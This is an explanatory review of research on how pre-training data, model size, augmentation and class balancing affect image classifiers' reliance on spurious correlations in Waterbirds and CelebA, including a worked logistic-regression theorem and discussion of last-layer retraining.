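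Consistency, the share of birds that keep the same label when the background changes, measures reliance on the background more directly. Ghosal and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto both a water and a land background, which gave 11,788 pairs. A classifier that uses only the background would score 0%. For the BiT network, the share of birds whose label changed with the background fell from 22.2% to 7.1%. This 68% drop is proportionally larger than the drop in either average or worst-group errors, so the higher error ratio does not mean that the network relied more on the background. All the networks' consistency scores are probably too high, though. The photograph collection behind Waterbirds contains exactly 11,788 images, so the pairs presumably include the birds used for training.

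In a longer journal version (2024), Ghosal and colleagues also trained ViT and BiT networks on Waterbirds from scratch. These networks fitted every training image, but their average test accuracy was only 54% to 73%, and they failed almost completely on the worst group. Pre-training on ImageNet-1k therefore already accounts for most of the worst-group accuracy that BiT reached. The networks trained from scratch cannot serve as a baseline for effective robustness, because none comes near the average accuracy of the pre-trained ones.

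### Data or training recipe?

DeiT-B and ViT-B share an architecture, but their pre-training recipes use different data augmentation, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the pre-training dataset. The journal version allows better comparisons because it adds three model families in which each architecture has one version pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and another on ImageNet-21k. DeiT-III is a later recipe for the ViT design, Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The results below are for the largest network of each family.

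| Network | Average, 1k → 21k | Worst group, 1k → 21k | Gain on worst group | Error ratio, 1k → 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 91.6% → 95.7% | 69.6% → 82.5% | 12.9 points | 3.6 → 4.1 |
| Swin-Base | 92.3% → 95.7% | 61.7% → 87.5% | 25.8 points | 5.0 → 2.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.3% → 93.1% | 66.1% → 76.7% | 10.6 points | 2.7 → 3.4 |

Worst-group accuracy rose with ImageNet-21k in every pair, including the smaller sizes, but never by as much as the 45 points between DeiT-B and ViT-B, the best-known comparison. The training recipe probably explains much of the difference. DeiT-B and DeiT-III-Base have nearly the same architecture and the same 1.3 million pre-training images, yet DeiT-III-Base scores 25 points higher on the worst group. A fair estimate of what ImageNet-21k adds on Waterbirds is therefore 6 to 28 points, the range across the BiT, DeiT-III, Swin and ConvNeXt pairs.

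Together, the two versions of the study include fifteen pairs of networks. The error ratio rose in all six convolutional pairs. Among the nine transformer pairs, it fell in six, rose in two and stayed level in one. Convolutional networks thus improved proportionally more on ordinary images than on the worst group, while most transformers did the opposite. The reason for this difference is unclear because the two families also differ in how they were pre-trained.

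The additional networks are also evidence against the original preprint's claim that transformers do much worse than convolutional networks when the pre-training set is small. The claim held for DeiT, but DeiT-III-Base has a higher worst-group accuracy than any of the convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. The journal version instead reports that both kinds of network have limited robustness after pre-training on ImageNet-1k.

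Modifying a transformer to withstand image corruption and adversarial attacks (small changes to an image meant to fool a classifier) did not help much either. The base version of RVT, which is modified in this way, reached 66.5% worst-group accuracy after pre-training on ImageNet-1k, slightly below DeiT-III-Base.

### Grey hair and bird species

The gains were much smaller on CelebA, where Ghosal and colleagues had the networks detect grey hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 88.0% for DeiT-B to 94.0% for ViT-B, and from 88.3% to 89.8% for the largest BiT network. As on Waterbirds, the error ratio fell for the transformer (3.3 to 2.3) and rose for the convolutional network (3.3 to 3.8).

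These networks had less room to improve, because the spurious correlation is weaker than on Waterbirds (about 80% against 95%). But their worst-group errors also fell by a smaller proportion, 50% for the transformer and 13% for BiT, compared with 81% and 51% on Waterbirds.

The results for the other two BiT networks are hard to interpret because the preprint and the journal version report different figures. In the preprint, the ImageNet-1k versions have worst-group accuracies of 90.2% and 90.9%, higher than the 89.8% and 87.7% of the ImageNet-21k versions. In the journal version, the same two ImageNet-1k networks have 84.9% and 83.1%, with unchanged average accuracies. ImageNet-21k pre-training therefore lowers worst-group accuracy for both networks in the preprint but raises it by almost five points in the journal version. Until somebody reconciles the figures, the CelebA results provide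 little evidence about whether more pre-training data helps convolutional networks.

The gains may be larger on Waterbirds because networks learn about birds from ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-1k has 59 bird categories, while the full ImageNet collection has several hundred, very likely including some of the 200 species from which the Waterbirds photographs are drawn. A network that has learned to tell a gull from a tern has learned to use shape and plumage, which are the core features for Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy could therefore rise without any general improvement in how it handles spurious correlations.

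The smaller gains on grey hair fit this explanation, but also several others. Removing the birds from ImageNet-21k and pre-training again would test this explanation directly. Ghosal and colleagues did not do this, so their Waterbirds results are best read as evidence about a task whose objects the larger pre-training set covers well.

### How much fine-tuning choices matter

Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on choices unrelated to the pre-training data. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest BiT network on Waterbirds with several kinds of augmentation.

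| Augmentation during fine-tuning | Worst group, ImageNet-1k | Worst group, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 63.6% | 75.1% |
| RandAugment | 64.3% | 78.7% |
| Mixup | 42.8% | 62.8% |
| CutMix | 20.7% | 40.8% |

RandAugment applies random distortions and colour changes. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. With the default settings, pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of the smaller ImageNet-1k raises worst-group accuracy by 11.5 points. Turning on CutMix lowers it by 34 points with ImageNet-21k and 43 with ImageNet-1k. A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k can therefore score well below one pre-trained on ImageNet-1k if only the first uses CutMix.

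The same augmentation can have the opposite effect on another architecture. For the small DeiT-III network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, Mixup raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 79.6%, and RandAugment raised it to 81.2%. Combining Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and colour changes lowered it to 74.8%.

Training time also matters. In one run of the small ViT, average test accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes through the data, but accuracy on the minority groups kept rising until about 50. Stopping when average accuracy levels off would lose some of that improvement. The BiT networks had far fewer passes than ViT, which makes the comparison between them less even.

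Published baselines for the same ResNet-50 show how large these effects can be. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports 72.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after standard training, while Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%. The average accuracies are identical, but the 12.6-point difference is about as large as the gain from ImageNet-21k for several of the pairs above. It probably comes from differences in regularisation and in how the researchers chose when to stop training. Comparisons of pre-training sets are therefore mainly useful within a single study, where one team fine-tunes all the networks in the same way.

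The number of fine-tuning images also has a large effect. Ghosal and colleagues cut Waterbirds to a quarter and then a tenth of its original size while keeping the group proportions the same. The smallest version has 480 images, only five of them showing waterbirds on land. For the largest DeiT-III network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.7% and then 60.6%. The largest BiT network fell from 80.5% to 62.1% and then 52.2%. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k evidently does not remove the need for examples that contradict the spurious correlation. Ghosal and colleagues regard these examples as the key to the benefit of pre-training.

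They also trained linear probes on the full Waterbirds set, leaving the pre-trained features unchanged. The ViT-B probe reached 68.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 89.3% after full fine-tuning. For the largest BiT network, the figures were 68.3% and 80.5%. The smallest ViT did worst, with worst-group accuracy near 0% with a probe and 71.7% after fine-tuning.

In ImageNet-RIB, by contrast, the networks with the most pre-training data kept far more of their robustness after linear probing than after full fine-tuning. ImageNet-RIB tests images unlike the fine-tuning data, while Waterbirds tests rare combinations of bird and background that do occur in it. The pre-training data also differ, because Ghosal and colleagues used no dataset larger than ImageNet-21k.

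Ghosal and colleagues conclude from the probes that good pre-trained features are not enough to make a network robust. This conclusion goes somewhat too far, because a probe trained on biased data can fail on waterbirds on land even if the features describe the bird well.

### What remains when the groups are balanced

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, trained 1,330 models to compare pre-training methods, data augmentation and learning algorithms. They combined seven pre-trained networks (ResNet-50 or ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k) with five ways of fine-tuning, and trained each combination several times on each of five datasets. Waterbirds accounts for 175 of the models, five for each combination.

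Unlike standard training, their procedure on Waterbirds used equal numbers from all four groups in every batch, so the network trained on waterbirds on land as often as waterbirds on water. This balancing requires group labels for the training data and removes most of the pressure to use the background. Any benefit from a larger pre-training set is in addition to the effect of this balancing.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with ordinary augmentation (random cropping and flipping) and with Group DRO. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, gives extra weight during training to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. MoCo pre-trains a network without labels by teaching it to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same picture.

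| Network | Pre-training | Ordinary augmentation | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k, labels | 76.3% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k, MoCo | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, labels | 88.5% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, labels | 80.7% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, MoCo | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 82.9% | 86.6% |

With ordinary augmentation, pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy by 12.2 points for ViT-B and 2.2 for ResNet-50. With Group DRO, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points for ViT-B and lowered it by one point for ResNet-50. At least on this dataset, more pre-training data and better use of group labels seem partly to substitute for each other, though the best result came from combining them.

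The MoCo results are further evidence that the number of images isn't all that matters. Pre-training ViT-B with MoCo on the same 1.3 million images raised its score by 8.4 points over pre-training with labels, about two thirds of the gain from switching to ImageNet-21k. MAE, which trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, raised it by 5.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that features learned without labels are less tied to high-level cues that turn out to be spurious. They also suggest that the finer categories of ImageNet-21k help by reducing ambiguity, which would fit the explanation based on bird species. Their experiments don't test either idea.

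Liu and colleagues also used the same networks on other kinds of shift, which allows a comparison between biased data and unfamiliar images. iWildCam consists of camera-trap photographs of wildlife, with test images from cameras absent from the training data. DomainNet tests networks on a style of image, such as paintings or clip art, that was absent from the fine-tuning data. The table gives the change from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, both with labels and with ordinary augmentation.

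| Dataset and score | ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | +12.2 points | +2.2 points |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | +0.1 points | +8.7 points |
| DomainNet, average accuracy | −0.3 points | +8.9 points |

Macro F1 balances missed animals against false alarms and counts every species equally. With additional pre-training data, ResNet-50 improved much more on unfamiliar images than on the Waterbirds worst group. ViT-B improved only on Waterbirds, partly because its ImageNet-1k version was already far ahead of the ResNet on the other two datasets. Whether the extra data helps more with new kinds of images or with biased data therefore depends on the network, so a study of only one architecture could have reached either conclusion.

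### Larger networks

Models pre-trained on more data are often larger too, so the effect of size needs to be examined separately. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They also varied the depth of VGG, an older convolutional design, and the width of two other networks. The pre-trained networks started from ImageNet weights, and the researchers trained matching ResNets from random weights. They used standard training without class-balancing, and trained all the networks long enough to fit the training data almost completely.

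On Waterbirds, larger pre-trained networks did better on the worst group in every series, and ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than ResNet-18. Without pre-training, size made almost no difference. On CelebA, size made little difference with or without pre-training, whether the networks detected blond hair or lipstick (with earrings as the spurious attribute). Pham and colleagues conclude that larger networks do not harm the worst group and sometimes help. Earlier work that warned of harm mainly concerned networks trained with extra weight on the minority groups.

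Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the pre-training set also determines whether a larger network helps. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three network sizes in each family, from smallest to largest.

| Family | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT / ViT | 41.8, 46.7, 44.6 | 71.7, 85.5, 89.3 |
| DeiT-III | 65.1, 69.8, 69.6 | 76.2, 80.8, 82.5 |
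| Swin | 50.7, 62.5, 61.7 | 78.5, 83.2, 87.5 |
| BiT | 63.5, 64.9, 60.3 | 75.1, 77.5, 80.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 63.2, 67.6, 66.1 | 69.6, 74.2, 76.7 |

In all five families, the largest network has the best worst-group accuracy when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but is slightly worse than the middle one when pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Most of the individual ImageNet-1k differences are small enough to be noise, but noise would be unlikely to produce the same pattern five times. A larger network seems to need more pre-training data before its extra capacity benefits the worst group.

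LaBonte and colleagues argue that Pham and colleagues were too pessimistic because they left the classes unbalanced. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 people without blond hair for every blond person. Class-balancing corrects this imbalance between labels and, unlike group-balancing, does not require anyone to label the backgrounds or the gender of the people. There are three common methods:

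- *Subsetting* discards images from the larger class until the classes are equal.
- *Upsampling* draws images from the smaller class more often.
- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on the smaller class.

The best way to balance classes depends on which classes contain the minority groups. On Waterbirds, subsetting discards more than two thirds of the landbirds, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water and lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, which helps. With upsampling or upweighting on CelebA, worst-group accuracy falls over long training runs until it is no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit the few blond men because each has so much influence on training.

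They then fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, all pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger networks did no better or did worse. The harm was most severe on a set of online comments, one of two language tasks they also included. When they repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues on Waterbirds, increasing the network's size helped much more with balancing than without it. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still had no advantage.

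LaBonte and colleagues found that larger networks helped even when pre-trained on ImageNet-1k alone. This does not directly conflict with the table above, because Ghosal and colleagues did not balance the classes. A larger network may need either a better pre-training set or a better-balanced task before it helps the worst group.

Balancing the classes still leaves differences between the groups within each class. LaBonte and colleagues looked for a cause in the network's features. For each group they calculated the covariance matrix of the features, which describes how widely they spread and in which directions, and took its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, the spread along the widest direction. They then compared the two groups in each class *y*:

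ρ(*y*) = λ₁(minority group in *y*) / λ₁(majority group in *y*)

The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run, except in one run on CelebA. Images from the minority group were therefore generally more scattered than images from the majority group with the same label, which may make them harder to classify. The class with the larger ratio usually also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups. This is only a correlation, and the group with the most scattered features was not always the worst group.

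Class-balancing may be a cheaper first step than pre-training on a larger dataset. LaBonte and colleagues obtained their best Waterbirds result by discarding landbirds until there were two for every waterbird and then upsampling the waterbirds. Their base-size ConvNeXt-V2, pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues measured 66.1% for an original ConvNeXt of about the same size pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, and 76.7% with ImageNet-21k pre-training. The newer architecture and different training settings probably account for some of the advantage, but the balanced network used about a tenth as many pre-training images as the ImageNet-21k model.

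## Why pre-training helps with new kinds of image more than with biased data

Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k label waterbirds on land far better than networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Cohen-Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models and more pre-training data cannot overcome dataset bias. In their view, pre-training helps a fine-tuned network with kinds of image that are missing from the task's training data, but does little about a spurious correlation in that data. They support this with a theorem about a very simple classifier and with experiments on ImageNet and CelebA.

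### In-support and out-of-support shifts

An *in-support shift* changes only how often familiar kinds of image occur. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If most of the cats in the test set are outdoors, the classifier will probably do badly because it learned to rely on the setting, even though the training data included some outdoor cats.

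An *out-of-support shift* introduces images that could not reasonably have come from the training data. If all the training photographs were taken in daylight, night photographs are out-of-support. A classifier may fail on them because its training did not determine how it should respond to darkness.

By these definitions, Waterbirds and CelebA test in-support shifts, since all four groups occur in the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that pre-training can help with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones. The rule covers fully fine-tuned networks. They acknowledge that zero-shot models, and networks in which only a new last layer is trained, are often more robust.

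### The theorem

The theorem concerns logistic regression, which multiplies an input vector *x* by a weight vector *w* and predicts one of two labels, *y* = 1 or *y* = −1, from the sign of the result. Training minimises

L(*w*) = Σ log(1 + exp(−*y* *w*·*x*))

over the training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. All the training inputs lie in a subspace *W* that has fewer dimensions than the full input space, which means that the training data never vary in some respect. The loss also has a minimum, reached at some finite *w*. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then converges to

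*ŵ* = *w*\* + proj(*w*_init)

where *w*\* lies in *W* and depends only on the training data, and proj(*w*_init) is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to *W*.

In the proof, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every update moves the weights within *W* and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The loss is strictly convex within *W*, so it has only one minimum there, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. The perpendicular part adds nothing to *w*·*x* when *x* lies in *W*, so two classifiers with different initial weights end up making the same predictions for every input in *W* and can differ only on inputs outside it.

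A version of the cat and dog example with three input dimensions shows what this means for pre-training:

- *Object* is 1 if the animal looks like a dog and −1 if it looks like a cat.
- *Background* is 1 outdoors and −1 indoors.
- *Darkness* is 0 by day and 1 at night.

All the training photographs show daylight, so darkness is always 0 and *W* is the plane of the other two dimensions. Suppose there are as many cats as dogs, object matches the label in 80% of the photographs (some animals are small or blurred), background matches it in 90%, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent. The minimum is then at an object weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and a background weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

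The table compares two classifiers, one with arbitrary initial weights and one that learned in pre-training to use only the object. A positive score means "dog", and all four test animals are typical-looking dogs.

| | Arbitrary start | Pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (object, background, darkness) | 0.5, −0.3, −4 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Weights after training | 1.39, 2.20, −4 | 1.39, 2.20, 0 |
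| Dog outdoors by day | 3.58 (dog) | 3.58 (dog) |
| Dog indoors by day | −0.81 (cat) | −0.81 (cat) |
| Dog outdoors at night | −0.42 (cat) | 3.58 (dog) |
| Dog indoors at night | −4.81 (cat) | −0.81 (cat) |

Before training on the task, the pre-trained classifier would have labelled the indoor dog correctly. Training on the biased photographs removed that advantage, and pre-training now changes the classifier's behaviour only in the dark. Both classifiers follow the background whenever it conflicts with the object, so by day they score 90% on average and 0% on indoor dogs and outdoor cats.

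The darkness weight of −4 is deliberately bad. A classifier that started with all its weights at zero would also ignore darkness, so good results at night don't require pre-training. The theorem shows only that the training data can't determine how the classifier behaves at night, so the starting weights do.

### Tests on ImageNet

Deep networks are far more complicated than logistic regression, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the rule empirically. They used 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet to set the trend line for effective robustness, then compared 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with that line. The largest had a billion parameters.

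No pre-trained model exceeded the trend by more than 1.80 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, the re-collected test set, but some of the same models were well above it on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings. The amount of pre-training data therefore cannot by itself explain when pre-training helps. This comparison doesn't yet show that bias limits the benefit, though, because nobody built a spurious correlation into ImageNet-V2.

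The next experiment used four artificial shifts. A tint replaces each pixel with a mix of 75% of its original value and 25% of a fixed colour.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 of the 1,000 classes are rare (probability 0.2 against 0.8) | The same 500 classes are common | In-support |
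| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with large patches, one pre-trained with CLIP and the other with AugReg. Both had close to zero effective robustness on the two in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the two out-of-support ones. To save computation, they used a single network trained from scratch, measured at different stages of training, as the baseline for each shift. This is a narrower basis than the 78 models above.

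They also tried fine-tuning methods meant to preserve what the network had learned in pre-training. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues had found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe on shifted data when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. Their remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network. Neither this method nor fine-tuning CLIP starting from its zero-shot classifier gave any extra effective robustness on the in-support shifts.

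CLIP did keep substantial effective robustness on the spurious tint when trained with a very low learning rate or for a very short time. This fits the theorem, which describes the end point of training, because a network whose weights have barely changed still behaves much as it did at the start. These settings were not a practical remedy, because they generally lowered accuracy on the shifted images too.

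Only the spurious tint resembles Waterbirds, but it is a much milder problem. Half of its training images, about 650 per class, have a random tint, whereas Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land. A network trained from scratch on the tinted images therefore has many chances to learn that colour is unreliable, so pre-training may have little to add.

### Splitting natural shifts

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained another network to tell ImageNet photographs from images in a shifted dataset. From its output they estimated, for each shifted image, the ratio

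p(image | ImageNet) / p(image | shifted dataset)

The out-of-support split contains the images with a ratio below 0.2, meaning they are more than five times as typical of the shifted dataset as of ImageNet. The remaining images form the in-support split.

| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of the 55 pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very little on either split |
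| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support split |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support split |

Out-of-support images are usually harder, which leaves more room for a gain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues controlled for this by reweighting the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support images, measured by how many of the baseline models got each image wrong. After reweighting, effective robustness on the out-of-support sketches and renditions fell but remained much higher than on the in-support ones.

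There are few in-support sketches, so the accuracy of a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about eight points. These are the sketches that look most like photographs. They were not selected for having a familiar cue that points to the wrong label, so they give only indirect evidence about spurious correlations.

ImageNet-V2 fits this pattern less well. The method placed 81% of the dataset's images in the out-of-support split, yet pre-training hardly helped with them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that these images look much like ImageNet, so the lower accuracy may come from harder examples rather than unfamiliar ones. That explanation is reasonable and consistent with their claim that pre-training helps only with out-of-support images, since they don't say it helps with all of them. But it also means that a network's ability to tell two datasets apart is a poor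 guide to where pre-training will help.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on CelebA

The CelebA experiment is a more direct test of a spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained 100 ResNets from scratch to detect blond hair, using random subsets of 5% to 100% of the training data, and fitted a trend between average and worst-group accuracy. They then fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on the full training set. The ResNets had high average accuracy but very low worst-group accuracy, and CLIP's worst-group accuracy was only very slightly higher than the trend predicted from its average accuracy.

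CLIP already had the information it needed, since the same model had high effective robustness after fine-tuning on just 64 images in which hair colour was unrelated to other attributes. Fine-tuning on the full dataset must therefore have made it rely on gender, or at least not stopped it from doing so. This is good evidence that strong pre-training doesn't protect a network from biased fine-tuning data, although it comes from one pre-trained model and one task.

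### Learning from the exceptions

Ghosal and colleagues explain their Waterbirds results differently. They argue that a pre-trained network generalises better from the few training examples where the spurious correlation fails, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. If so, pre-training would help with biased data as long as the data contain some of these exceptions.

The idea comes from research on language models. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each other. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this pattern fails. A model trained from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS, chance level. The same model with pre-training scored 62.5%, and a larger one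 pre-trained on ten times as much text scored 77.1%.

The training set of 393,000 pairs contained 727 exceptions like those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues removed a small fraction of the training data, starting with the clearest exceptions, most of the pre-trained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. They concluded that the pre-trained models had learned from the exceptions in the training data and could not extrapolate to patterns missing from it.

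Some exceptions are also harder to learn from. On a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the training data contained 247 exceptions, but pre-training helped little or not at all. Tu and colleagues suggest that these exceptions need more examples because they depend on subtle differences in word order. When they trained models directly on such pairs, accuracy rose slowly and reached only about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples, whereas with the HANS pairs it quickly reached 100%.

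Ghosal and colleagues ran a similar removal experiment on Waterbirds. They deleted a growing share of the waterbirds on land, up to 90%, which left five images, and fine-tuned a small ViT and a small BiT network on the remaining data. Worst-group accuracy fell gradually for both networks, but it fell faster for BiT, which was close to random guessing at the largest deletion. A general shortage of data cannot explain the decline, because even then only about 1% of the training set had been removed.

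The experiment clearly shows that these networks depend on the exceptions. It is weaker evidence that *more* pre-training helps a network learn from them, because both networks had the same ImageNet-21k pre-training and differed mainly in architecture. The language experiments test this better because they compare models with different amounts of pre-training text, but the largest model was only slightly more robust than the others as the exceptions disappeared.

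### Raw gains and gains above the trend

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ghosal and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues report effective robustness, which excludes any gain along the trend line.

Zero effective robustness means that pre-training helped the worst group about as much as any other change that raised average accuracy by the same amount. That can still be a large benefit, particularly where more task data would be expensive or impossible to collect.

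The Waterbirds results cannot show whether the claim of Cohen-Wang and colleagues is correct, because the networks trained from scratch are too inaccurate to provide a trend line. BiT relied less on the background after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, but it is unknown whether the drop was larger than its rise in average accuracy would predict.

### When exceptions are very rare

One result from Cohen-Wang and colleagues supports the account based on exceptions, even by their own measure, effective robustness. They repeated the spurious tint experiment with different shares of class-specific tint. Effective robustness stayed close to zero at most levels but was higher when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, which left only about 130 images per class with a random tint.

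They suggest that such a shift is "close" to an out-of-support one. Randomly tinted images are so rare in training that handling them resembles extrapolation, which pre-training improves. In an appendix, they interpret the findings of Tu and colleagues the same way. They say pre-training can help to a limited extent by helping models extrapolate better from a few exceptions, but it cannot remove the underlying bias.

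The cat and dog example gives some mathematical support for this reply. Suppose that object and background always agreed in the training photographs, and that both matched the label 90% of the time. The training inputs would then lie along a single line, and an indoor dog (object 1, background −1) would be perpendicular to it. Training could not change the indoor dog's score, so the pre-trained classifier would keep its initial score of 3 and label the dog correctly. If the training set contains even a few indoor dogs or outdoor cats, then by the theorem the starting weights make no difference once training has converged. But only those images push the weights in the relevant direction, so convergence is slow when they are rare, and some of the pre-trained preference would remain after a realistic amount of training.

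Real networks also get a new final layer, which has no learned preference between object and background. This may be why the language models fell to chance when most of their exceptions were gone, even though the example suggests that a pre-trained preference could survive.

However, the reply makes the rule of thumb less clear-cut. Only 5% of the birds in each Waterbirds class have the "wrong" background, so if the 90% tint is nearly out-of-support, Waterbirds is as well. Pre-training should then bring some effective robustness on Waterbirds, which is close to what Ghosal and colleagues argue. Yet CLIP gained very little on CelebA, even though only 5.7% of its blond people are men. The number of exceptions may matter more than their share, since the CelebA training set contains 1,387 blond men. None of these experiments varies the share while keeping the number fixed.

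Results from newer language models are also mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training data with spurious correlations at 10% and 90%. Models often, but not always, performed worse at 90%.

### Networks that fit every training image

The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, and fine-tuned networks often violate this assumption. If a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its weights by any number greater than 1 reduces the loss. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the weights grow without limit. In the cat and dog example, a minimum exists only because the object cue is wrong for 20% of the animals.

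*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a perfectly informative core feature as among the most canonical cases in research on spurious correlations. Perfect training accuracy is common in practice. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, five of the six ImageNet-21k networks that Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned in their original study labelled all the training images correctly, including those in the smallest group.

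*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in this situation, the direction of a linear classifier's weights converges to the *maximum-margin* classifier from any initial weights. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose decision boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If the object cue in the cat and dog example were always right, this classifier would use the object alone, even with 90% of the backgrounds matching the label. Given unlimited training, a linear classifier would therefore label every indoor dog correctly, with or without pre-training.

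However, convergence is extremely slow. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the remaining error in the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log(*t*) after *t* steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Real training ends long before the starting weights stop mattering. A classifier that starts by using the object would label indoor dogs correctly throughout training, while one that starts by using the background would get them wrong until its object weight had grown large enough. Pre-training can therefore help with an in-support shift under these conditions.

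The training curves from Ghosal and colleagues are consistent with this. For the small ViT, the average training loss was near zero after 20 passes through Waterbirds, but the loss on the minority groups took about 40 passes to level off. However, a deep network does not necessarily come to rely on the bird, because it has enough features to fit a few exceptions individually, as the ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues apparently did with the 56 waterbirds on land.

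The theorem also treats the inputs as fixed, so pre-training can change only the initial weights. In a deep network, pre-training also shapes the features that the final layer receives. Suppose better pre-training made the object cue in the original example right for 95% of the animals instead of 80%. Its weight after training would rise from 1.39 to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, above the background's 2.20, and the classifier would follow the object whenever the two conflicted. Average accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%, and accuracy on indoor dogs and outdoor cats from 0% to 95%, although the training data were as biased as before.

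Full fine-tuning can improve or damage these features, so the result depends on both the pre-training and the task data. Networks trained from scratch can also learn better features from more task images. This may be why a pre-trained network can gain many points on the worst group and still lie on the same trend line as networks trained from scratch.

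## What balanced data recovers from pre-trained features

When a fine-tuned network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the error may come from its features or its final layer. Better pre-training mainly affects the features, because the final layer is new and learns its weights from the task's biased data. Last-layer retraining shows how much of the error comes from each.

### Why a small balanced dataset can be enough

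In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which freezes a trained network and replaces its final layer. The new layer is the average of ten logistic regressions, each fitted to a different group-balanced subset of held-out images.

*You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations* (Mehta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) reports about 1,200 images in the Waterbirds validation set, only 133 of which show waterbirds on land. A subset balanced across the four groups can therefore contain at most 532 images, about a ninth of the size of the training set. The method requires a group label for each held-out image.

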